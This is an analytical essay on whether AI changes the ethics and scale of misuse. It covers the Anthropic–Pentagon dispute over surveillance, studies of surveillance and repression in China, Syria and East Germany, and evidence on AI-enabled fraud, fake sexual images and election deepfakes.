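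Parnell answered for the Department the same day. He denied any interest in illegal mass surveillance and wrote that the military would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions, as Ford (2026) reported in *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*. The second argument, about who decides, is the stronger. Voters can remove a president and courts can overrule one, but nobody elected Anthropic. A company that could veto lawful military uses might one day veto something most citizens want. Ball, who sided with Anthropic, granted that wanting all lawful uses was reasonable in principle, but he called the term abnormal in defense contracts. He noted that a missile contract does not promise that the buyer may use the missile for anything legal.

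The argument that the law already forbids mass surveillance is weaker, because it depends on what the law counts as surveillance. Ball gave the example of a weather app that tracks its users and sells their locations. In many areas of national security law, he said, a government that buys such data is not conducting surveillance. The time analysts needed to study each person limited the practice. Parnell could therefore be right that mass surveillance is illegal, and Amodei could be right that the government may lawfully assemble a picture of anyone's life, because they meant different things by "mass surveillance".

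The phone-records program shows the danger of relying on the word "lawful". Officials could truthfully say that a court had approved it and renewed that approval about every ninety days. But the oversight board concluded that Section 215 had never authorized the program. The law let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation, and the government had treated the whole country's records as relevant to investigations that did not yet exist. The law also gave the NSA no power to collect anything. In a statement, Medine found no bad faith on anyone's part. Officials relied on a legal theory that the public had no chance to hear for seven years, because the court published no opinion explaining its reasoning until after the leak.

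On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a supply chain risk, and three days later the Department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate laws. Meanwhile, the Department reached an agreement in principle with OpenAI. Ball said OpenAI was counting on technical safeguards to make its models refuse domestic mass surveillance. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Department was ready to move all its classified AI work off Claude within weeks.

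In August a federal judge in Northern California ruled that one of the designations was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was the kind of security risk the 2018 law covers.

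Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request in a brief, which Vincent covered for the news site DefenseScoop on October 21. The request was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

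Both lawsuits are about the government's power to shut out a supplier, so neither will settle whether an agency may use AI to combine the records it buys. That legal question, which divided Parnell and Amodei, is as open as it was in February.

### Whether computers create new wrongs

Philosophers argued about the same question decades before language models, when they debated whether computer ethics should be a separate subject. Donald Gotterbarn, a computer scientist, thought it should not, at least in the broad sense, because the printing press, the car and the airplane had all changed society enormously without each getting its own ethics. In *Computer Ethics: Responsibility Regained* (1991), he argued that the subject should be limited to what computing professionals have the power to decide in their own work. In his view, using a computer to steal or spy is an ordinary wrong that ordinary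 ethics covers.

Applied to surveillance, Gotterbarn's view would focus on the people who build the tools and what they should refuse to build. That fits poorly with the Department's position, even though both start from the idea that the wrong is an old one. Engineers still have a duty not to help spy on innocent people, even when the customer has promised to obey the law.

Maner argued that some ethical problems in computing are unique, but only those with no good parallel outside it. He looked for them in the unusual properties of computers, such as how cheaply they work or how exactly they copy. For example, copying a program leaves the owner with the original, so ideas about theft apply poorly. Tracking one suspect's car by GPS would not qualify, because a team of detectives following it in cars is a good parallel.

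Tracking a whole population would probably fail this test too, because the Stasi is a parallel. Most people who learn about East Germany conclude that a government should not keep files on millions of its citizens to protect the ruling party, and they can apply that conclusion to software without a new moral theory. The continuity view is right about this, but it gives no reason to relax, since nearly everybody condemns the old practice it points to.

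The parallel fits some kinds of AI surveillance better than others. People hate the Stasi largely because it opened letters, blackmailed the reluctant, and turned colleagues and friends into informers. Software that analyzes location data bought from a weather app does none of this, and the user has technically agreed to the sale. Someone could reasonably think the Stasi was wrong because it kept secret files, or because it made people betray each other, and these two views lead to different rules for purchased data.

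The philosopher James Moor wrote in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) that computers keep creating "policy vacuums", because people can program them to do almost anything, including things that nobody has made rules about. Often people cannot write a sensible rule until they have decided what the new activity is. Moor also noticed that computers work out of sight, which makes some abuses, including surveillance, easy to hide. The government's bulk buying of location data fits his description well, since it looks like both a search and a purchase, and lawyers have rules for each.

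Johnson's position that computers produce new species of old moral problems seems to fit this evidence best. Officials learning more about people than they should is an old problem, but they can now do it without following anyone, opening a letter or recruiting an informer, and many existing rules apply only when someone does one of those things.

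## Whether cheaper surveillance has led to more watching and more repression

If the scale-change view is right, governments that can watch people more cheaply should watch more of them, and the people they watch should be worse off. On the continuity view, a government's motives and laws should matter much more than its tools. There is strong evidence that lower costs lead to more watching. There is also good evidence that more watching leads to more repression, though most of it comes from one dictatorship. Whether repression, or the fear of it, changes how people behave depends on the kind of surveillance they face.

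### From lower cost to more watching

After the Supreme Court ruled against the police in the *Jones* case of 2012, the FBI's general counsel, Andrew Weissmann, said that the Bureau had to turn off about 3,000 GPS trackers. Agents could not have followed that many cars in person. With the five-car teams that Bankston and Soltani priced, following all of them around the clock would take

**3,000 cars × 5 agents × 168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours per agent = 63,000 agents**

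The FBI had fewer than 14,000 agents. They would not have needed to follow every car day and night, and they might have tailed a few anyway, but most of this tracking must have been additional.

Geofence warrants spread even more visibly. Police use them when they have a crime scene but no suspect, to make a company, usually Google, hand over data on every phone that was in a set area around the scene at the time. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, for example, officers asked about all phones within 150 meters during one hour, and eventually got three names. Google received its first such warrant in 2016, according to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which held that getting this data counts as a search. Google received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

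That elevenfold rise in two years more likely happened because police departments heard about the method from each other and Google made it easier by working out a standard procedure with them. Falling prices probably do not explain it, since a geofence request was already cheap in 2018. A technique can become cheap years before its use grows quickly, so a forecast based on prices alone may get the date badly wrong.

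The number of warrants also understates how many people they reach, because a geofence covers everyone who was nearby, while a detective tailing a suspect watches one person. If the average request covered 30 phones (an invented figure), 11,000 requests would have covered 330,000, nearly all of them belonging to people who had done nothing wrong. But the police used these warrants to investigate crimes, with a judge's approval, so the figures show how much surveillance took place, not how much of it was abusive. The Supreme Court also noted some uncertainty about how often the technique works.

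In July 2025 Google began storing this location history on users' phones instead of its servers, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for it. One company's decision closed off the main source of this data while computing was still getting cheaper. This fits the continuity view, because an institution's choice mattered more than the price. The privacy gain is only partial, since the police can still ask other companies for location data.

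### License plates and faces

Cameras that read license plates record far more people than geofences do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, collected figures from 173 American agencies that together scanned 2.5 billion plates in 2016 and 2017. On average, 99.5% of the scans had no link to a suspected crime. By 2025, Flock Safety, which sells such cameras to police departments, homeowners' associations and shops, said its network was scanning more than 20 billion plates a month. The two figures cover different sets of cameras, so they don't give a growth rate, but the increase is clearly very large.

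The use of face recognition has grown too, from a lower base. Detectives in New York asked the police department's face-recognition unit for 7,024 searches in 2018 and 9,850 in 2019, and about a quarter of the searches each year produced a possible match. Even in 2019, there was only about one search for every ten major felonies in the city. British police went further and scanned passing crowds. Forces in England and Wales sent out vans with live face recognition 63 times in 2023 and 256 times in 2024, when they scanned nearly 4.7 million faces.

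Some officers have used these tools for personal reasons. In 2023 the police chief of Sedgwick, a small town in Kansas, looked up the cars of his ex-girlfriend and her new boyfriend in the Flock system 228 times in about four months. He could hardly have followed both of them in person while running a police department. But officers were abusing databases long before plate readers became common. The Associated Press counted more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which American officers were fired, were suspended or resigned over such misuse, usually after looking up people they knew. Plate readers can show an officer where an ex-partner drove on a given day, in addition to the home address available in older databases.

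It is hard to say whether misuse has become more common. American police do not have to report it to any national body, and any count depends on how well departments check their logs. The Sedgwick chief's searches can be counted only because the software recorded them, whereas a detective who sat outside an ex-wife's house in 1975 left no such record. A rise in documented misuse could therefore come partly from better records.

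### Digital surveillance and arrests in China

Dictators have trouble finding their most determined opponents because people hide opinions that could get them punished. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argued that a government that cannot tell radicals from people with milder complaints has to keep everyone fairly content, for example with welfare payments. Once it can identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper, so better surveillance should lead to more arrests and less welfare.

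Xu tested this using the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China built in stages. The first phase linked population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and added software that searched websites for signs of unrest. If a petitioner on the police blacklist booked a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the petitioner. The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012.

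Because counties got the system at different times, Xu could compare the change in counties that had it with the change in counties that did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of permanent differences between counties and of nationwide changes in any given year. It fails if the police expected trouble in certain counties and built the system there first, so Xu ran a second comparison that adjusted for each county's repression the year before. If one of the two methods is right, the true effect should lie between their estimates.

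| Effect of digital surveillance | Difference-in-differences | Adjusting for the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Local security spending (first phase) | +11.6% | +3.6% |
| Political prisoners per county per year (second phase) | +0.095 | +0.084 |
| The same, without Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing | +0.109 | +0.042 |

The average county had 0.13 new political prisoners a year, so an increase of nearly 0.1 is proportionally large. Welfare spending still grew in counties with the system, but by about 31 million yuan a year less than elsewhere, while security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more. Agricultural spending also grew more slowly.

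The effect on arrests is small in absolute numbers, at about 63 extra prisoners a year across 660 counties (0.095 per county). The count is far from complete because it relies on cases that human rights groups heard about, which came to only some 5,000 detentions in twelve years. By 2017, arrests in the third wave of pilot counties had fallen back to the level of other counties. Xu suggested that the police might have already jailed most local dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

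The result on security spending is weaker than the one on arrests. Xu counted the first phase as finished in the roughly 40 prefectures whose police won a ministry award for completing it, and as unfinished in the other 280. Police forces that win awards may also be good at getting money, and security spending also pays for courts and policing ordinary crime. The camera pilots are a better test because the ministry spread them fairly evenly across provinces to show off the system, and past political arrests did not predict which counties it picked.

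### Governments that fear unrest buy more surveillance

Chinese officials buy more surveillance where protests are more common, so a simple comparison between places can make surveillance seem to increase unrest even when it reduces it. Suppose that one city would have 40 protests a year without cameras and another would have 10. If the police put cameras in the first city and these prevent a quarter of its protests, it still has 30, three times as many as the city without cameras.

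Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched 9,267 reports of protests, public demands and threats in China with nearly three million government contracts, and picked out those that police and other security agencies had signed with makers of face-recognition software. A prefecture that had one standard deviation more unrest than usual in one quarter bought 0.20 standard deviations more face recognition in the next. In their data, that is roughly 18 more incidents and 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases rose only a little before the unrest and much more just after it, so officials were mostly reacting to it.

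To check that unrest caused the purchases, they used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police cannot control. Unrest that they could attribute to weather also led to more purchases. Their headline estimate using this method was 0.38 standard deviations, almost double the original one. But the method divides the data at random, and when they repeated it with 100 different starting points, the median estimate was 0.24, which is probably the better guide.

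When the weather made unrest more likely, unrest rose less in prefectures with more face recognition software. An increase of one standard deviation in the software cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, and a similar increase in both the software and high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half. Cameras without the software did not reduce unrest, so recognizing people in the footage seems to have mattered more than filming them.

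The weather is random, but prefectures choose how much face recognition to buy, and those that buy a lot may also arrest more people, have better officials or be richer. Beraja and colleagues checked several of these possibilities. Software bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and state banks, did not reduce unrest, so the effect is probably not because these prefectures have more modern local government in general. Past unrest didn't explain the result either. However, some of the estimates are only weakly significant, and the data come from news reports in a censored country. Beraja and colleagues also warned against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

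Protests may have fallen because the police arrested the organizers or because people stayed home, expecting to be recognized, so the drop does not necessarily mean more repression. Xu's figures suggest that arrests explain at least some of it. Both studies cover years before police could use language models to read people's messages, so they are evidence about cameras and databases. Cheap monitoring of what people say could have a larger effect, but nobody has measured it this way.

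### When a government cuts the connection

During the Syrian civil war, Bashar al-Assad's government watched the internet but sometimes shut it down across the country. The political scientist Anita Gohdes compared these shutdowns with daily records of killings. According to Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone*, killings rose by an average of 26.3% on the day before a shutdown and by 8.6% during it.

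Gohdes thought that the government cut the connection to stop rebels from coordinating while it attacked them. In a summary for the political-science site Good Authority, she reported that the rise was particularly strong where the two sides were fighting directly. The government may also have wanted to hide its atrocities. The timing counts somewhat against this explanation, since a government with something to hide would black out the country before the killing started. Deaths are harder to record when the internet is down, so the 8.6% could be too low.

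She also used text-classification software to sort records of Syrian killings into targeted and indiscriminate ones. Areas with better internet access had more targeted killings, and areas with little access had more indiscriminate violence. The abuaardvark blog post *Repression in the Digital Age* summarizes her reasoning that an open internet helps protesters organize but also shows the government who they are. Without that information, the government may attack everyone it suspects of sympathizing with them.

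Information may therefore have reduced one kind of violence while increasing another, so more surveillance does not always mean more deaths, even if it puts the people on the government's list in greater danger. The evidence is hard to interpret because the army's control of an area affected both its internet access and how the army behaved there. A besieged town, for example, might have had no working connection and no protection from shelling.

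### Replacing older methods or adding to them

Surveillance technology replaces some labor. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought face recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. In Xu's data, surveillance also led local governments to spend less on welfare than they otherwise would have. Cheaper repression may thus hurt people who never get arrested, by giving officials less reason to buy their support.

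But the technology has not replaced local police and neighborhood workers, because somebody still has to act on the information to stop a protest. Han Zhang calls the Chinese system a "two-layer panopticon", after the prison design in which guards can watch every cell. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes the theory, in which digital systems let governments watch local police and neighborhood workers as well as the public. According to the theory, governments used to have little idea whether these agents were really patrolling and reporting.

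Some argue that officials can limit abuse by refusing orders or carrying them out slowly. AI might remove that limit without replacing any officers, if superiors can use it to see who skipped their visits. Neighborhood workers who could once quietly leave a neighbor alone would then have to explain why.

Minxin Pei's work on Chinese informants also supports the view that surveillance relies on people and technology together. In an interview with Cheung (2024), Pei distinguished cracking down after an event from "preventive repression", which stops people before they act. Prevention needs far more information, since the police have to find people who have not done anything yet, so cheap technology should help it most. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe how the government combined digital tools with grassroots organizations after Xi Jinping took power in 2012,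 while also suppressing civil society more harshly.

Xinjiang, the region in western China where most of the country's Uyghurs live, is the most extreme example. According to a leaked government document that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a police data platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant internment camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention. Software helped to choose the targets, but the repression was still broad.

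The region also hired tens of thousands of police at about that time, so technology did not replace labor there. The continuity view explains part of what happened, because Chinese leaders decided to build the camps, and other provinces with similar technology did not get them. But the speed of the selection fits the scale-change view. Sorting 24,000 suspects in a week from informants' written reports would have been a huge job, and officials with weaker evidence might have detained fewer people or rounded up whole villages. Nobody knows which, so it is unclear whether the technology increased the number of people detained.

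Technology thus seems to have replaced patrols and some concessions to the public, and in Syria perhaps some indiscriminate killing. In China it has mostly made an existing apparatus more effective. Whether total repression rises depends on what a government does with the labor it saves. The government could cut its police budget, but Xu found that security spending rose.

### Stasi informers and lost trust

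Surveillance can harm even people who are never detained, by making them afraid of each other. The best evidence comes from *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019), which studies how the Stasi's informers affected East Germans after reunification. Simply comparing counties with many and few informers could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more of them where people were already discontented or distrustful.

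They used the borders between East Germany's districts instead. The central government made nearly all policy in Berlin, but each district's Stasi office could decide how heavily to recruit. Neighboring counties on either side of a border therefore lived under almost the same policies with different numbers of informers. The East German government had drawn those borders in a hurry, and Germany abolished the districts in 1990, so differences at the borders are more likely to come from the Stasi than from older local traditions.

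An increase of one standard deviation in the number of informers per person, which is more than a third of the average, had these effects after reunification:

- Trust in strangers fell by 0.1 standard deviations.
- Monthly income fell by 84 euros.
- The share of time that people spent unemployed rose by 1.4 percentage points.
- People became less interested in politics and less likely to say that they would vote.

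Trust declined before incomes did, which fits the theory that distrust harmed the economy. Lichter and colleagues traced much of the economic damage to people getting less education. No part of East Germany was free of the Stasi, so they could only compare heavily watched counties with even more heavily watched ones, and could not measure the effect of the whole system. People also seem to have known, or learned later, how closely the Stasi had watched them. Nearly thirty years after the Berlin Wall fell, those from places with more informers were more likely to say that someone had informed on them.

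Cameras might do less damage to trust than informers, who pose as friends. In *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, Xu (2020) ran a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance made students less willing to take part in politics, but digital surveillance did less harm to their trust in other people and to the government's legitimacy. A serious weakness is that students may have hidden their views, because a wrong answer can be risky in China. Xu found a similar pattern in a national survey.

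If this is right, digital surveillance has another advantage for a dictator besides its lower cost. The Stasi frightened people into silence but also made society more suspicious and poorer, while a camera network may produce much of the same silence without those effects. Still, when Chinese survey respondents learned that the state used digital tools for mass monitoring and targeted repression, their support for the tools fell, most of all for intrusive ones such as monitoring phone use.

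### Chilling effects

The chilling effect is the idea that people censor themselves when they think someone may be watching. Jon Penney, a legal scholar, tested it using Wikipedia page views after Snowden's leak in June 2013. Views of 48 articles related to terrorism fell by a fifth or more and kept declining. Reading about al-Qaeda is legal, so these readers seem to have been avoiding suspicion rather than punishment. The Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026) reports Penney's finding that people became wary of reading about important questions of public policy.

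The Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the leak, probably sent many people to articles about terrorism, so some decline was likely once the news moved on, even without the leak. Penney compared these articles with other Wikipedia traffic, which makes it less likely that a general fall in readership was responsible, but no comparison can fully separate fear of surveillance from fading interest in a particular subject. Page views also don't show whether readers gave up or found the information elsewhere.

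Legal critics have doubts about chilling effects in general. The law professor Leslie Kendrick argued in 2013 that American courts had based free-speech rules on guesses about how much speech a law would deter, with little evidence. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that people could not sue over Army surveillance of civilians if they could show only that the program's existence discouraged them from exercising their First Amendment rights. The Court did not decide whether the surveillance had changed people's behavior.

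In response to the conventional account, Penney (2025) proposes in *Chilling Effects* that people who feel watched not only avoid illegal acts but also conform to what they think others expect of them. This would explain why readers avoided legal articles. It would also make chilling harder to measure, since people who drift toward the majority view may not notice that they have changed.

*AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, published on Schneier on Security, makes the most ambitious prediction, that AI surveillance will stifle social change. Same-sex relationships and marijuana use were both illegal in America, and they became accepted partly because people broke the law and others saw that little harm followed. Perfect enforcement would have prevented this. That is a good argument for leaving some laws imperfectly enforced, but it is weaker as a forecast because it assumes that governments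 will use the surveillance to punish people for minor offenses.

East Germany also shows that watching a population does not always prevent protest. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in one of the most closely watched countries in history, and the police did not stop them. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but its files were of little use once people stopped expecting punishment. The same cameras could therefore frighten people much more in a country where they expect punishment than in one where they don't.

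### Data that would settle the question

Most of the studies cover China, Syria or East Germany, where courts did little to restrain the police. They cannot show whether cheap surveillance leads to more repression in a democracy, which is what Amodei and Parnell were arguing about. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* reasonably calls for more comparative and case-based research, even among dictatorships.

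For democracies, search logs would be the most useful data. Police departments could publish how many times officers searched each system, how many people each search covered, what crime it concerned and whether it led to an arrest. An independent auditor could check a random sample for misuse every year, using the same method. The rate of misuse per thousand searches would then show whether abuse was rising with use or only becoming easier to detect. If the rate stayed the same while searches rose tenfold, ten times as many people would be victims.

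To measure the effect of surveillance on repression, researchers need cases where surveillance arrives for reasons unrelated to politics, such as a factory delay that might give one city its cameras a year before another. They also need records of political arrests that do not depend on the police who run the cameras, or on activists whom those police may have jailed. Xu's pilot counties come close to meeting the first requirement, but the prisoner database falls well short of the second.

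Google's change in July 2025 makes it possible to test what happens when surveillance becomes more expensive. It took a cheap tool, the geofence warrant, from thousands of police departments at almost the same time, for reasons that had little to do with crime in any one city. Researchers could compare departments that had often used these warrants with those that had rarely used them. If the heavy users turned to other companies' location data and kept watching as many people, demand for surveillance matters more than any particular tool. If they solved as many robberies as before without a substitute, much of the watching was unnecessary.

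## Whether other misuse of AI resembles surveillance or nuclear weapons

Police forces watched more people once surveillance became cheap, while governments have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, whether because of fear, principle or luck. People can also use AI to make fake sexual images, commit fraud, mislead voters, break into computers and perhaps produce biological weapons. All of these abuses existed before AI, so any comparison with surveillance or nuclear weapons has to begin with how much AI adds to them.

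### Marginal risk

This addition is AI's marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating it. They were writing about open models, which anyone can download and run, but the steps would work for most technologies:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Work out how much of the abuse happens without the technology.
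3. List the existing defenses, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that the technology adds harm that those defenses do not stop.
5. Consider how easily people could build better defenses.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. A researcher might show, for example, that a model gives accurate facts about a dangerous disease but not check whether Wikipedia gives the same facts. A model that writes convincing phishing e-mails, which trick people into clicking a harmful link or revealing a password, adds little risk if spam filters catch such e-mails whether a person or a model wrote them.

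In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two cases. They judged that open models added little to the danger from people searching for software flaws but added considerably to the problem of fake sexual images.

AI companies use similar tests to decide which dangers to plan for. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only severe harms that are "net new", meaning nobody could already cause them at the same scale or cost with older tools. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, compared models with search engines and textbooks. Meta's 2025 framework based its limits on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

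The trouble with all such tests is that the baseline moves. Suppose that each new model makes some abuse 20% easier than it was with the tools available just before (an invented figure). No single release looks alarming, but after ten of them the abuse is easier by a factor of

**1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2**

A company that compares each of ten models with the one before it, or with a competitor's model already on the market, could approve all ten. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

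One remedy is to fix the baseline in time, as OpenAI did for some thresholds by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. With a fixed baseline, though, a new model can appear responsible for harm that people could already do with a model they downloaded last year. The right baseline depends on the decision being made. A company deciding whether to release one more model needs to know what that model adds, while a government deciding whether an old crime needs new rules should care about the total change, whichever release caused it.

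### Why criminals leave most people alone

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, argues that most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many neglect basic security, because someone who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally open its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. People in computer security often assume instead that users are only as safe as their weakest protection, because an attacker will find it.

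Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates attacks by how their costs grow. One more copy of a spam message costs almost nothing, so the spammer's best strategy, as Herley says in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, is to "attack everyone as often as possible." Tailored attacks take work on each victim, so they are profitable only against people who are visibly much more valuable than average. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) concluded that ordinary users do not need to defend themselves against every technically possible attack, since many would never make money.

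An attack on one person pays if

**p × G > C**

where *p* is the chance that the person falls for it, *G* is what the criminal would gain and *C* is the cost of trying. Someone who has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5,000 is worth $5 to a criminal, and is safe as long as an attack costs more than that.

If AI makes tailoring cheap, the effect depends on how many people are just below the line. Suppose that 1,000 people are worth $50 each to a criminal, 100,000 are worth $5 and 10 million are worth 50 cents:

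| Cost per attack | People worth attacking | Criminal's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1,000 | $40,000 |
| $1 | 101,000 | $449,000 |
| $0.10 | 10,101,000 | $4.5 million |

In this example, when the cost of an attack falls 100-fold, the number of people worth attacking rises about 10,000-fold. The figures are invented, but wealth is spread roughly like this, with a few rich people and many poor ones. Those 10 million people had been protected in practice by the expense of attacking them, just as the driver was protected because police could not afford to follow him.

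Real growth would probably be slower. Criminals have to move the stolen money, often through people who lend out their bank accounts, and AI does little to help recruit these people. Potential victims also get warier as more attackers try the same tricks, so *p* falls.

The argument also applies only to criminals who want money. A teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate doesn't need to profit from it, so all that matters is how much effort it takes. When people commit abuses out of spite, desire or political conviction, the need to make a profit gave victims less protection even before AI.

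### Fake sexual images

People made fake nude pictures with Photoshop long before generative AI existed. Kapoor and colleagues also mention a Telegram bot that used older machine learning to make more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Newer tools take much less skill. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot on X, made about three million sexualized images in eleven days around New Year 2026. That estimate includes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as nudes, so it is not strictly comparable with the Telegram figure.

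The best counts over time are of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), it found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, and about 4,600 AI-generated images. In the first half of 2026 it found 6,310 images, about 2.75 times the 2025 pace, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

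A percentage increase from a base of 13 videos means little, and the counts depend partly on where the analysts look. A defender of the continuity view can also point to AI's small share of the charity's confirmed reports. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery in 2025, up from 291,730, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Only 491 reports contained realistic AI imagery, up from 193, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). AI imagery therefore appeared in about one report in 635 and accounted for roughly 1.5% of the year's increase.

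So AI is not yet a major cause of the trade in these images, but the number of reports does not reflect a change in who the victims are. Making such an image once required contact with a child, an existing picture of abuse, or some skill in faking one. Now someone with little skill can make one of any child whose photograph is online. The IWF's analysts also recognize children they know from real abuse in AI-generated scenes, so the same child can be victimized repeatedly.

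Under-18s in the UK can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. They made 420 reports of images they thought were fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Not all of these images came from AI, and some of the rise may be because more children have heard about the service.

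### Fraud

Con artists were writing letters in the names of imaginary prisoners and heirs centuries before e-mail. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The FBI classed 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as related to AI, and these accounted for $893 million of the reported losses (4.3%).

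The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. Most of the money in these cases went to investment scams, which are expensive for victims with or without AI, so the gap does not show that AI makes fraud twice as lucrative. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 when victims mentioned AI and $117,000 when they did not.

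Losses were also growing fast before criminals had chatbots. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and the biggest percentage increases of recent years had already happened:

| Year | Reported losses | Increase on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
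| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

This is good evidence for the continuity view, although growth might have slowed more after 2022 without AI.

The share of fraud that involves AI is almost certainly higher than 4%, because the FBI relies on victims to notice it. A person who exchanged messages with a fake investment adviser for two months usually cannot know whether a person or an AI wrote them. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) reports that when the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams last year, 78% did not know they were being cheated. The FBI began tracking AI-related complaints only in 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

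Criminals can tailor scams cheaply without new technology. Much investment fraud comes from compounds in Southeast Asia, where gangs force trafficked people to spend their days chatting with potential victims. This forced labor made long, personal deceptions cheap enough to try on a huge number of people. The FBI thinks scammers now use AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. If software replaces the captives, fewer people may suffer in the compounds, but the gangs can reach more victims abroad.

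Experiments show that AI can tailor phishing e-mails to their recipients. Fred Heiding and colleagues, including Lermen and Schneier, sent phishing e-mails to 101 volunteers in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). A generic message got 12% of recipients to click. Messages tailored by human experts got 54% to click, as did messages from an AI system that researched each person and wrote the e-mail by itself. The researchers estimated that automation could make such attacks up to 50 times as profitable when criminals target enough people.

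When Reuters and Heiding tested AI-written scam messages on 108 older volunteers in 2025, about 11% clicked on a link. The study was small, and clicking on a link does not necessarily mean losing money. But AI can still increase criminals' profits if it writes almost as well as an expert for a few cents.

### Political deception

Four days before the British general election of 1924, the *Daily Mail* published a letter in which the Soviet official Grigory Zinoviev seemed to urge British communists to prepare for revolution. It was almost certainly a forgery. Labour lost the election, although its total vote went up, and historians still argue about whether the letter affected the result.

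Many people expected a wave of such forgeries in 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries holding elections. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had both worked on the marginal-risk framework, found that half had no deceptive purpose. Some campaigns, for example, used AI to translate a candidate's speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that anyone could have made something similar to each deceptive one without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, found that misleading content made with ordinary editing or false captions was about seven times as common in its collection as AI-generated content. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation that fact-checkers flagged on its apps, though the company has an interest in a low figure.

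Public fakes also tend to get caught. In January 2024 a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice in a phone message telling New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Reporters exposed it within a day, and regulators later fined the consultant $6 million. During Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She denounced it and won easily.

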